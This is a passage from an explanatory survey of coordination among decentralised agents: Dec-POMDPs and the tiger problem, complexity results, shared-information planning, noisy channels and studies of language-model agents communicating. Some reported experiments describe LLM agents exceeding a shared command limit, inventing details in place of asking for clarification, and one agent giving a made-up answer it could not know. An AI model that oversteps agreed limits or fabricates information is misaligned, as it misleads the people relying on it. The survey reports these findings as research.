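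Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, turned a standard single-agent puzzle into a small example of this problem. Two agents stand in a corridor with one door on the left and one on the right. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, with even odds. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen. If both listen, each privately hears a growl from the left or right, which matches the tiger's side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next step and both agents hear a random growl, so an agent that was listening can't tell that its partner opened anything.

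| What the agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

### The formal model

A Dec-POMDP describes such a problem with nine elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
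|---|---|---|
| Agents, D | The members of the team | Two agents |
| States, S | The ways the world can be | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| Actions, Aᵢ | What agent i can do at each step | Open left, open right, listen |
| Transition function, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ | The tiger stays put if both listen; otherwise even odds |
| Observations, Ωᵢ | What agent i can observe | Growl on the left, growl on the right |
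| Observation function, O(a, s′, o) | The probability of joint observation o after action a leads to state s′ | Each agent hears the correct side with probability 0.85 if both listened; otherwise 0.5 |
| Reward function, R(s, a) | One number for the whole team | The payoffs above |
| Horizon, h | The number of steps | Two or three in the examples below |
| Initial distribution, b₀ | The probability of each starting state | 0.5 for each side |

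A joint action contains one action per agent. A joint observation contains one observation per agent, and each agent sees only its own. The observation function models the noise in these observations. A Dec-POMDP with a single agent is an ordinary POMDP, and if that agent can also see the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

An agent's policy gives its next action for every sequence of observations it could have made so far. The planner looks for the joint policy, one policy per agent, with the highest expected total reward over the h steps. In Nair and colleagues' version, planning is centralised but execution is not, so each agent knows the others' policies but not their observations. The usual methods also treat the problem description as common knowledge, but Anwar and colleagues stress that agents may be unsure which Dec-POMDP is the true one.

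### Reasoning about what the partner has heard

A single agent facing the two doors could forget the individual growls and keep only a belief, meaning a probability for each state. After one growl on the left, it would give probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. After two, the probability would be

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97.

An agent acting alone could choose well from that number, but an agent with a partner needs more, because the value of opening a door depends on what the partner does. On the last step, if the partner is sure to listen, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the treasure is behind it. If the partner is sure to open a particular door, the agent should open the same door, whatever it has heard, because doing so earns more if the treasure is there and loses less if the tiger is. If the two could decide together, opening the same door would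 beat listening once they were 69% sure.

The partner's action depends on what the partner has heard. An agent that has heard two growls on the left is 97% sure of the tiger's position, but the probability that its partner also heard two on the left is only

0.97 × 0.85² + 0.03 × 0.15² ≈ 0.70.

Nair and colleagues therefore have each agent keep a probability for every combination of a state and a sequence of observations its partner might have made. After two growls there are eight such combinations, and each further round of listening doubles the number. Because the agent already knows its partner's policy, its probabilities for what the partner heard also give it probabilities for what the partner will do. It therefore avoids the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs in the mail game.

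Suppose the agents have two steps. After listening once, each is 85% sure which side the tiger is on. That would be enough to justify opening a door if both were certain to open the same one, but they hear the growl from different sides about a quarter of the time. If each opens a door based on what it heard, the second step is worth −12.2 on average, mostly because they sometimes open different doors. If only one of them opens a door, the step is worth −7.5. The best plan is to listen both times, for a total of −4, even though the game ends before they can use what they hear the second time.

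Suppose the agents can tell each other what they heard after the first step, perfectly and without penalty. With probability 0.745 the growls agree, so both agents are 97% sure where the tiger is and open the same door. Otherwise the growls cancel out and the agents listen again. The expected total reward rises from −4 to +10.8.

With three steps, agents that can't communicate do best if each listens twice, then opens a door only if both growls it heard came from the opposite side. If an agent has heard two growls on the left and its partner follows the same rule, opening the right door is worth 11.1 on average and listening is worth 3.7, so the agent should open the door. The table shows what could happen next and what the agents would have done if they had pooled all four growls.

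| What the partner heard | Probability | Chance that the tiger is on the left, given all four growls | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 70.1% | 99.9% | Both open the right door | Both open the right door |
| Once on each side | 25.5% | 97% | This agent opens the right door and its partner listens | Both open the right door |
| Right twice | 4.4% | 50% | They open different doors and lose 100 | Both listen and lose 2 |

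Pooling raises the expected three-step total from 5.2 to 13.0. Some of the gain comes from avoiding the disaster in the last row, but much of it comes from the middle row, where the partner hesitates but would have joined in if it had known what the first agent heard.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first published in 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy gets much harder when there are two agents. They asked whether any policy earns at least a given total reward within a horizon shorter than the number of states. For an MDP, a computer can answer this in polynomial time. For a POMDP, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it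 is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, whereas for PSPACE-complete problems this is only widely believed. Exact planning for a Dec-POMDP most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

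The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may be neighbours, and turns it into a game. Each agent sees one randomly chosen grid position and must name a tile for it without knowing which position its partner sees. The team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules, for instance if both agents see the same position but name different tiles. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if their policies contain a valid tiling of the entire grid, which is exponentially larger than the puzzle's description. If each agent could see both positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together, which are easy to find.

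In the tiger problem, the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. Each agent has three actions and two possible observations, which gives it 27 policies for two steps and gives the pair 729 joint policies. The number of joint policies rises to about 4.8 million for three steps, 2 × 10¹⁴ for four, and 10⁶⁰ for six. Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't avoid this difficulty in general. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) note in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the best one is also NEXP-complete.

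Designers can instead improve one agent's policy at a time. Nair and colleagues fix the partner's policy, find the best response to it, then swap roles and repeat until neither policy changes. On a desktop computer of the time, trying every policy for the agent being improved took more than five minutes for three steps of the tiger problem, while building the best response step by step took 30 seconds for seven steps. The result is always a Nash equilibrium but may not be the best plan. When the penalty for one of the joint mistakes was smaller, the search sometimes stopped at a worse plan, and the researchers had to restart it from random policies to find the best one. Sokota and colleagues warn that such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

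Some problems are easier because of their structure. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, including problems where one agent's actions don't affect the other's part of the world or what the other observes. They also find that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they study. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the agents' lack of a shared belief, and notes that a channel that makes every observation public removes the jump. The two results are compatible because such a channel shares everything, while the worst case with communication includes problems where messages are too limited or too heavily penalized to help.

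### Planning as a single agent

Most teams share some of their information, such as a map, a log or everything that happened more than a minute ago. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use this shared part to turn the team's problem into a problem for one decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator that knows the shared information but none of the agents' private observations. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that maps private information to an action. It can't choose the actions directly because the right action may depend on what an agent has seen privately. In the tiger problem, a prescription could be "open the right door if you have heard two growls on the left, open the left door if you have heard two on the right, and otherwise listen".

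Sokota and colleagues explain that each agent can run its own copy of the coordinator, so no real coordinator is necessary. The copies all receive the shared information, so they produce the same prescriptions, and each agent applies its own prescription to what it has seen.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategy for the original team corresponds to a coordinator's strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal one for the team. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP, whose hidden state includes the agents' private observations and memories as well as the state of the world. It can summarise all the shared information in one probability distribution over this hidden state, and work backwards from the last step to find the best prescriptions.

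In their smallest example, two agents see a shared signal, each also sees a private signal, and each then chooses one of two actions. Every signal has two possible values, so an agent can face four combinations of signals. That gives each agent 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair 256. A coordinator who has seen the shared signal only needs to choose a rule for each agent that maps its private signal to an action. Each agent has four such rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all, compared with 256 pairs of strategies.

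Suppose that in the three-step tiger problem each agent learns, one step late, what its partner heard. When the agents make their final choice, each knows both growls from the first round but only its own from the second. The best prescription is to open the door opposite the first growls if they agreed, and otherwise to listen. An agent should open that door even if its second growl contradicts the first two, because it is still 85% sure of the tiger's position and knows that its partner will open the same door. The expected total reward is 8.8, compared with 5.2 when the agents share nothing and 13.0 when they share everything immediately.

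The approach takes more computation as the number of prescriptions grows. If each of N agents has A actions and H possible private histories, there are roughly A^(N × H) joint prescriptions. With the one-step delay, each agent has two possible private histories, so there are 9 prescriptions per agent and 81 pairs. If the agents share nothing, each has four possible private histories after two growls, which gives 6,561 pairs. After ten growls, each has 1,024 possible private histories, and no computer could list the prescriptions. The approach therefore helps most when agents share information often enough to keep their private histories short, and with no shared information it amounts to planning everything in advance.

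Learning algorithms can use the same idea. Sokota and colleagues tested six methods on six tiny cooperative games, tuning each method over nine settings and averaging 32 runs. Q-learning, a standard learning rule, solved all six games when it chose prescriptions based on shared beliefs, but only three when the agents used it independently. Of the other four methods, three more elaborate ones solved four games each, and the last solved one. Such scores measure this kind of reasoning only if the games require it, which a designer has to check for each benchmark.

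Larger games need approximations. The Bayesian action decoder of Foerster and colleagues extends the approach to two-player Hanabi, but according to Sokota and colleagues, its approximations keep it from solving some games small enough for brute force. Their method searches a limited number of prescriptions at each step. It solved two games with up to tens of thousands of states in most runs, but it can't handle Hanabi.

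### When agents wrongly think they share an observation

The copies of the coordinator agree only if their inputs agree. Nayyar and colleagues assume a shared memory that every agent can read and recall perfectly, and a fixed protocol for what goes into it. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) likewise presents the method as one for a subclass of decentralised systems. It lists delayed and periodic sharing among the arrangements where researchers have applied variations of the method.

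Agents that communicate over an unreliable channel should treat each message as another noisy observation, not as part of a perfect shared memory. Suppose the agents have two steps and, after the first, tell each other where they heard the tiger. One heard it on the left and the other on the right, so both should listen again. But noise reverses both messages. The first agent now thinks both heard it on the left and opens the right door, while the second thinks both heard it on the right and opens the left door. They lose 100, although each was 97% sure of a reward. If noise independently reverses each message with probability 0.1 and the agents make no allowance for it, their expected total reward falls from 10.8 to 6.8. That is still much better than the −4 they can expect without communicating, so even an unreliable channel can be useful.

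Noisy sensors can cause the same trouble even when agents send no messages. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers agents that can see one another and work out which objects are in everyone's view. They can treat those objects as common knowledge and use them to choose joint actions, with a shared random seed if they need to randomise. This requires all of them to observe the objects identically. If random noise affects even one agent's sensor, the others can't deduce what is common knowledge.

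*Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two robots heading for the same goal. Each robot uses its own data to plan the best pair of movements, then carries out its part. If they haven't shared their latest observations, they may choose different pairs. Each robot's movement would have been safe if the other had followed the same plan, but together the two movements cause a collision.

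Robots can check whether they will choose the same joint action despite their different beliefs. A robot first finds the best joint action given its own data. It then checks whether its partner would choose the same action under every observation the partner might have made. Finally, it does the same for every observation the partner might think the robot has made. If the chosen action is the same in every case, the robots can act without communicating. Otherwise, they share data and repeat the check. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two growls on the left would fail the check, because a partner that heard one on each side would choose to listen.

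Kundu and colleagues prove that two robots using this procedure always choose the same joint action after finitely many exchanges, even if their beliefs still differ. A relaxed version requires agreement for only some of the possible observations, which reduces communication but may give only a probabilistic guarantee. They tested the methods in a simulated search-and-rescue task and with real robots that mapped their surroundings by camera. The proofs assume that messages arrive instantly and without noise, so they don't cover cases where a robot wrongly believes its data got through.

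### What each agent needs to know

Full sharing is often impractical, and much of what an agent could learn about its partner would not change how the agent acts. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who needs to know which side of the road others drive on and whether they stop at red lights, but not their destinations or whether their cars are automatic.

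They make this precise by grouping all the partner policies that have the same set of best responses. An agent that knows which group its partner's policy belongs to can respond optimally. Further detail about the policy is irrelevant, and with less information the agent might not know its best response. In one of their games, player X chooses A or B and player Y chooses C, D or E. Both players get 1 if X chooses A and Y chooses C or E, or if X chooses B and Y chooses D. Otherwise, both get 0. X needs to know only whether D is more likely than C and E combined, less likely or equally likely, not the probability of each choice.

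In the tiger problem, suppose that one possible partner listens at all three steps, while another listens twice and then opens a door if its growls agreed. The best response to either is to follow the second partner's policy, so an agent doesn't need to know which partner it has, even though the team's expected reward is −0.3 with the first and 5.2 with the second. Lauffer and colleagues define a finer grouping for cases where the expected reward matters too, such as when an agent has to decide whether a task is worth starting.

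An agent would need to know if its partner had learned the meaning of the growls backwards and opened the tiger's door whenever the growls it heard agreed. If the agent had heard two growls on the left, it would do best to open the left door too on the last step. The tiger is probably there, but the partner will probably open that door anyway, and the penalty is 50 instead of 100 if they open it together.

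Lauffer and colleagues developed algorithms that compute these groups for problems with several steps, and applied the algorithms to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with and without full visibility. To keep the computation tractable, the algorithms consider only policies without random choices. The groups specify what an agent needs to know about its partner's policy, but an agent that knows the policy may still need information about the world that only the partner has observed.

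### What no exchange of messages can reveal

Even agents that share everything they observe may not know which state they are in. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that if agents only exchange messages based on their own observations and earlier messages, they can't distinguish two states that their combined observations don't distinguish. Every message is a function of what the agents observed, so if two states produce the same observations, they also produce the same conversation and the same final action, regardless of the number of agents or rounds of discussion.

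A team can guarantee a correct action only if, for each possible set of pooled observations, one action is correct in every state that could have produced it. If k states look the same and each needs a different action, the team's worst-case chance of success is at most 1/k, even if it chooses at random. New observations can help, as can a hint from someone who knows more. To guarantee success, the hint must contain at least log₂ k bits, rounded up.

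Heng tested this by asking a language model to work out the current value of a shared setting in 40 tasks where three teams had changed, reverted and reapplied it. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes produced between 12 and 17 correct answers, none significantly better than chance. After Heng added one sentence stating the missing event, the model solved all 40 again.

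A designer can use this result to diagnose a failure by checking whether the agents' combined observations were enough to determine the right action. If they were, the agents failed to communicate or use what they had. If not, the agents needed another sensor or a record of the missing event. With noisy observations, the answer is rarely definite, so the designer has to ask how likely each state is. In the tiger problem, any sequence of growls is possible with the tiger behind either door, so pooling observations never guarantees that the agents will choose the right door. When four growls split evenly between the doors, discussion leaves the tiger equally likely to be behind either one, but listening again can help because it produces new observations.

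Agents may fail to coordinate even when they have the relevant information. Heng also ran a task in which three language-model agents shared a limit of 20 commands. They exceeded the limit in all five runs without a live count and in four of five runs with one. A live count can fail to prevent this because two agents can each see that one command is left and both use it. The agents stayed within the limit only when the software that ran their commands kept the count and blocked the twenty-first.

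## Choosing what to send over an unreliable channel

Agents that pool their observations do much better in the tiger problem, but only if the observations get through and the receiver interprets them as the sender intended. Real channels garble messages, and many lack the bandwidth to carry everything an agent has seen. The sender therefore has to choose what to send and in what form, and the receiver has to decide how far to trust what arrives.

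### When to ignore a message

Suppose the scout and the opener in the burning building both know that the left-hand door is the safe one 80% of the time. Smoke turns one in four of the scout's signals into the other signal.

The opener receives "right". Either the right-hand door is safe and the signal arrived intact, which has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, or the left-hand door is safe and the smoke flipped the signal, which has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The probability that the right-hand door is safe is therefore

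0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) ≈ 0.43.

The opener should go left whether the message is "left" or "right", so it can ignore the lamp. Always going left succeeds 80% of the time, while obeying every message succeeds only 75%. The lamp becomes useful once the flip rate falls below 20%, the prior probability of the less likely door.

*Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von Stengel, 2012) gives the general rule. For each state, the receiver multiplies the state's prior probability, its own payoff for identifying that state correctly, and the probability that the channel would turn that state's signal into the one that arrived. It then acts on the state with the largest product. The payoffs can change the receiver's choice. If success were worth twice as much when the right-hand door is the safe one, the products after a "right" message would be 0.30 for right and 0.20 for left, so the opener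 should follow the message.

They call a code a Nash code if the sender would want to keep to it, given that the receiver decodes in this way. On a channel that carries strings of two symbols and may flip each symbol independently, every code is a Nash code, provided the receiver breaks ties consistently. Even a very bad code qualifies, such as one whose signals for the two doors differ in only one symbol out of ten. On channels with three or more symbols, some codes are unstable, because the sender may have an unused symbol that would get through more reliably. The code that is best for the receiver is always stable, but a stable code may not be the best one, so a designer can't conclude that a code is reliable because two agents keep to it.

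### What repetition can and cannot fix

The scout could send its signal three times. With a 25% flip rate, the majority of three copies is wrong 15.6% of the time, compared with 20% if the opener ignores the lamp and relies on the prior. The opener can reduce its error to 12.8% by combining the two and going right only when all three copies arrive as "right", since two against one isn't enough to outweigh an 80% prior. Copies sent together need no reply, so they avoid the harm that endless confirmations can do in the mail game. But they help only if the errors are independent. If one cloud of smoke garbles all three copies in the same way, the majority is no more reliable than a single message.

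Now suppose the doors are equally likely to be safe and the smoke flips only 5% of signals, but there is a 20% chance that the scout comes from a manufacturer that uses the reverse code. An opener that reads the signal by its own code goes wrong if the codes agree and the smoke flips the signal, or if the codes differ and the smoke leaves it alone:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23.

With three copies and a majority vote, the channel's error falls from 5% to 0.7%, but the opener's error falls only to about 20.4%. More copies bring it closer to 20% but never below, because repetition corrects channel noise but not convention mismatch. If the left-hand door were safe 80% of the time, as before, the opener should ignore this scout no matter how many copies arrived.

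The robots would do better to use some of their signals to find out which code the scout uses. Suppose both can see a staircase on the left. The scout first signals the staircase's side, then the safe door. If the first signal matches the opener's own signal for "left", the opener reads the second by its own code, and otherwise it reverses the second. The opener now chooses the wrong door only if the smoke flips exactly one of the two signals, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

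| What the scout sends | Opener's error if both know they share a code | Opener's error with a 20% chance of the reverse code |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 5% | 23% |
| Three copies | 0.7% | 20.4% |
| Five copies | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| One test, then one signal | 5% | 9.5% |
| Two tests, then one signal | 5% | 6.9% |

A test requires something that both robots can already see, and the opener has to know that the first signal is a test. So the robots still need to share one convention, but it is much simpler than a full code.

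### What a message has to preserve

When the evidence is richer than the side of a door, the sender must also decide how to summarise it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three things that can go wrong when agents built on language models pool evidence. The form of the message may discard information needed for the decision (sufficiency), the sender may pick the wrong evidence (selection), or the receiver may misuse the message (utilisation). They tested each on small artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer. They used two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and, as a check, a small model from the Gemma family.

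Agents can save bandwidth by reporting only how likely they think an outcome is, and sometimes this loses no information. In one task, three agents had to judge whether a machine was faulty. Each had a private sensor that was right 70% of the time. They also all saw the same inspection report, which was right 75% of the time in half the cases and uninformative in the other half. Suppose an informative report and two of the sensors point to a fault, but the third sensor doesn't. The agents' separate odds of a fault are 7 to 1, 7 to 1 and 9 to 7. Multiplying them gives 63 to 1, which is far too confident because it counts the report three times. Dividing out the two extra counts gives 7 to 1, which is what someone with all the evidence would conclude. With this correction, both Qwen models reached the correct joint probability in every case.

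Reporting confidence worked in the sensor example because the sensors' errors were independent once the machine's true condition was fixed. It fails when pieces of evidence matter only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both connectors are equally common, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. Sharing these estimates doesn't help, but naming the two connectors would settle the question. Alice could convey her half of a two-part state to Bob through her confidence because, unlike these agents' confidence, hers depended on what she saw.

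In a fuller version, orders and products also had a capacity and a temperature rating. When agents exchanged probabilities, both Qwen models and Gemma each judged 44 of 60 cases correctly. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications instead, all three judged all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better-calibrated agents would not have closed the gap.

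Chu and Shen can calculate this loss in advance. They measure errors by log loss, which penalises giving low probability to what actually happens. They take the lowest log loss achievable from the probability reports and subtract the lowest achievable from the underlying evidence. For the simple connector task, the difference is one bit, which is all the information there was. In nine versions of another task, the calculated differences ranged from zero to one bit, and the larger Qwen model's measured difference was always within 0.03 bits of the calculated one. The smaller model's results were further off because it made mistakes of its own. A designer who can write down how the evidence arises can therefore check a message format before building anything.

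### Asking first

Selection is hard when the sender doesn't know what the receiver needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent had a manual listing a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knew which code the machine was showing. If the first agent has to send its message without knowing the code, the number of bits it needs to be sure of including the right decision is proportional to the length of the manual. If the second agent sends the code first, six bits for the code and one for the decision are enough for a 64-entry manual.

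The agents could exchange 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When the error code was sent first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed rule sent as much of the manual as would fit, they each answered 74 correctly. Only seven entries fitted, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. The models did slightly worse when they chose the entries themselves, with 66 and 69 correct, because they sent fewer entries than they had room for. When everyone could see the error code from the start, both methods scored 100.

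However, the advantage of asking first came from a wasteful format that labeled each entry. Chu and Shen also wrote the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries in an agreed order. A 64-entry manual then took at most 33 tokens including the query, and the larger Qwen model answered all 50 sampled cases without anybody asking first.

A compact message leaves more work for the receiver. A manual of 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens in this format, but the same model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, even though it had received the whole manual. With a reasoning allowance eight times as large, it found all 25. Asking first also found all 25 and sent only 28 tokens, but it needed three calls to the model instead of one and used about eight times as much computation as reading the whole manual with the smaller reasoning allowance.

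Asking first can fail because the agent leaves out the query, as Gemma did in 32 of 50 exchanges. It answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 when the fixed rule sent part of the manual. Its answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the query and the right entry arrived. The smaller Qwen model occasionally left out the query too, and the agent that gave the final answer then usually guessed with complete confidence. A designer who saw only the score might have concluded that asking questions doesn't help, when the agents had often not asked any.

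Chu and Shen's channel limits the length of messages but never alters them. On a noisy channel, the compact format has another weakness, because one wrong digit can corrupt four entries and one missing digit shifts every entry after it. An error in a labelled entry damages only that entry. Redundancy that would be wasteful on a clean channel can therefore limit the damage from noise.

### Training agents for a bad channel

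When agents learn their own signals, no designer chooses the format. They can learn to cope with unreliable channels if they train on them, and what they learn depends on the kind of disturbance. *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (Cope and Schoots, 2024) tests this in a small game with three objects and five symbols. First, a teacher and a student both see each object in turn, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. Then only the teacher sees one of the objects and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the object.

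Agents trained on this game in the ordinary way didn't use the opportunity. Each pair settled on one fixed code out of a possible 60 and scored perfectly in self-play. With partners from other training runs, they were right 39% of the time, not far above the 33% they would get by guessing.

Cope and Schoots tried two ways of disturbing the channel during training. In channel permutation, the channel applies a new random shuffle of the symbols for each whole episode. To the student, each episode is like meeting a partner with a new code, so it has to learn the code from the opening phase instead of relying on a fixed reading of the symbols. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%. In message mutation, the channel randomly replaces individual symbols in the opening phase. The researchers also changed the training objective to reward both agents for sticking to the code the student had actually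 received. With 30% of symbols replaced, accuracy with strangers reached 98%.

Too much disturbance lowered accuracy with strangers, which fell to 49% when the channel replaced every symbol. The channel was choosing a distinct symbol for each object, so teachers never learned to do this themselves and couldn't do it once the disturbance stopped. Permutation has no disturbance level to tune, but it took longer to train, and its teachers ignored the code in use. When another program set the code in the opening phase, they still sent their usual symbol. Such teachers can instruct a student that adapts to them, but they can't adapt to a team that already has a code.

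All the tests with strangers used a clean channel, so how well the agents would cope with noise is untested. The tests show that disturbance in training can prepare agents for unfamiliar conventions, which is only one part of preparing them for unfamiliar partners. The game is also very forgiving, because it sets aside time for learning the code and mistakes during that time do no harm.

Lost messages call for a different remedy, because the receiver can often tell that something is missing and try to fill the gap. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, study teams whose members normally send one another everything they observe. Each agent also runs a neural network, with a memory of earlier steps, that predicts how the team's observations change from one step to the next. When a partner's observation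 fails to arrive, the agent substitutes the prediction and acts as if it were the actual observation.

An earlier method trains the predictor to be equally accurate about everything that happens in training. Kafadar and colleagues point out that much of this is random exploration or behaviour that the agents will soon abandon, so they give more weight to steps on which the team did better than expected. Each step gets the weight max(0, 1 + A), where the advantage A measures how much better an action turned out than the team's average. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 in each batch. This focuses the predictor on what teammates do when they are working well together.

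They compared the two predictors on five simulated tasks with two to four agents, varying the probability that messages arrive. The table gives the average score with the standard predictor, then with the weighted one. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | No messages arrive | 20% arrive | All arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the target, the other sees both agents' positions | −102.6 / −37.5 | −35.9 / −26.3 | −24.4 / −24.3 |
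| Four agents, each seeing one axis of the map | −1264.4 / −1133.6 | −981.7 / −937.0 | −834.4 / −834.4 |
| Two agents, each seeing one axis of the map | −213.8 / −188.9 | −171.4 / −163.5 | −153.8 / −153.8 |
| Three agents that cannot see one another | −422.0 / −424.6 | −421.5 / −423.5 | −423.4 / −423.4 |
| A speaker guides a listener to a target | −27.0 / −27.4 | −26.6 / −29.0 | −27.2 / −27.2 |

The weighting helped in three tasks, most in the first, where it recovered more than 80% of the performance lost when no messages arrived. In the other two, the standard predictor scored about the same with no messages as with all of them, so there was no lost performance to recover, and the weighted predictor did slightly worse when 20% of messages arrived. The experiments dropped each message independently at random, whereas a wall or a jammed radio blocks many in a row.

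With this method, the part of the agent that makes decisions also can't tell when messages have been lost. The opener in the burning building weighted each signal according to the flip rate, but these agents treat a guess made after ten steps without a message like a fresh observation, so they can't become more cautious as their information gets older. The predictor also learns from the agents' own teammates, so it would presumably fill the gaps with the wrong behaviour for a partner it hadn't learned from.

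### Messages in natural language

Agents built on language models usually write to each other in ordinary prose, which no manufacturer has to define in advance. But a message can be grammatical and relevant and still differ slightly from what the sender meant. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that this creates a failure with no equivalent in classical theories of coordination. In those theories, an agent sends either the right message or the wrong one, whereas meaning can drift a little with every exchange between language models without an obvious error at any step.

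*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) gives a reason to expect such drift. A model's internal state holds more than its sentences can express, so each message compresses that state and the receiver rebuilds it imperfectly. On this argument, the errors add up over many rounds. Both works argue for drift without measuring it. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed in rewriting tasks and in long conversations with simulated users. The drift levelled off, and reminding the model of its goal reduced it. This is encouraging for agents that keep the original goal in view, but it is weaker evidence about a chain of agents in which each sees only what the previous one wrote, because later agents don't have the original goal to refer back to.

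A single handover in such a chain can be enough to lose the meaning. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave ambiguous requests to teams in which one agent interpreted the request and others acted on it, for instance by booking travel or placing trades. The underlying model, GPT-4o, asked for clarification every time when it worked alone, but no agent in the teams asked in any of the four scenarios, each run three times. The planner picked one of the many towns called Springfield, and an unspecified "trade" became an order to buy. In two of the scenarios, the later agents could not have noticed the invented detail because the message they received was no longer ambiguous, just as a receiver cannot detect a flipped signal that arrives as another valid signal.

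The experiment was small, used a model that was already old, and gave agents narrow roles with no instruction to ask questions. Designers can add that instruction. They could also forward the user's original words to every agent, but the agents may then duplicate one another's work. In another experiment from the same study, an allocator divided a market-research report among three agents, and they duplicated more when they could read the user's request as well as their own assignments.

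### Wrong assumptions about what the partner can see

To decide what to send, an agent has to know what its partner lacks. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) tested this with a puzzle of coloured shapes in a row. One agent, Alice, knows only the order of the shapes, and the other, Bob, knows only the colour of each shape. Each turn, both send a message and update their own copy of the puzzle. If each sends everything it knows, they can finish in two turns.

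GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this and solved all 30 five-piece puzzles and every 20-piece puzzle. Older and smaller models tended to send one fact at a time. Without feedback on their progress, Claude 3.5 solved 67% of the five-piece puzzles, the open-weight model OSS-120B solved 53%, and GPT-4o solved 43%. GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama model solved none and mostly ignored each other's messages, although a single copy of either could solve most puzzles when it had all the information.

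In an early version of the experiment, some agents shared nothing. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents assumed their partner could see their moves as well as their messages, so they changed the instructions to state that only the message would get through. This didn't remove the problem entirely. In one GPT-4o transcript, Alice assumed that Bob could see the order of the shapes and asked him to confirm that it matched. Bob could not know the order but gave one anyway, and it was wrong. The agents were mistaken about what the other could know, even though there was no noise in either message and both understood the words.

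More feedback didn't always help. Claude 3.5's success rate rose from 67% to 87% when the agents learned which positions in their own copy were wrong, but fell to 37% when they also learned which positions in their partner's copy were wrong. Alice could not see Bob's copy, so a list of its errors was hard to interpret. The strongest models succeeded under every kind of feedback, so this weakness may matter less as models improve. However, the puzzle is simple and leaves plenty of room for sending everything.

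When a channel can't carry everything, agents can withhold information they aren't sure of. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to household robots that search for different objects and tell one another what they find. A language model judges whether an object one robot has seen is the one its partner wants, or is likely to be near it. The robot sends a message only if the model's probability for that judgement passes a threshold, which the researchers set using labelled examples from 20 simulated homes. They report that robots using this method succeeded more often and finished sooner than robots using the other methods they tested.

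The threshold makes sense given the two-door example, where a message that was wrong too often was not worth reading. It depends on new homes resembling the 20 in the sample. It also gives silence a meaning, so an agent that receives nothing cannot tell whether a message was lost or its partner has seen nothing useful.

### When agents know that they cannot hear everyone

An agent may also know that some messages never reach it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) examines how this affects language models in a four-player stag hunt, a standard game about trust. Each player hunts either a hare, which earns 3 points whatever the others do, or a stag, which earns 10 points if all four hunt it and nothing otherwise. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will hunt it too. If they decide independently, that means a chance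 of about 67% for each of them.

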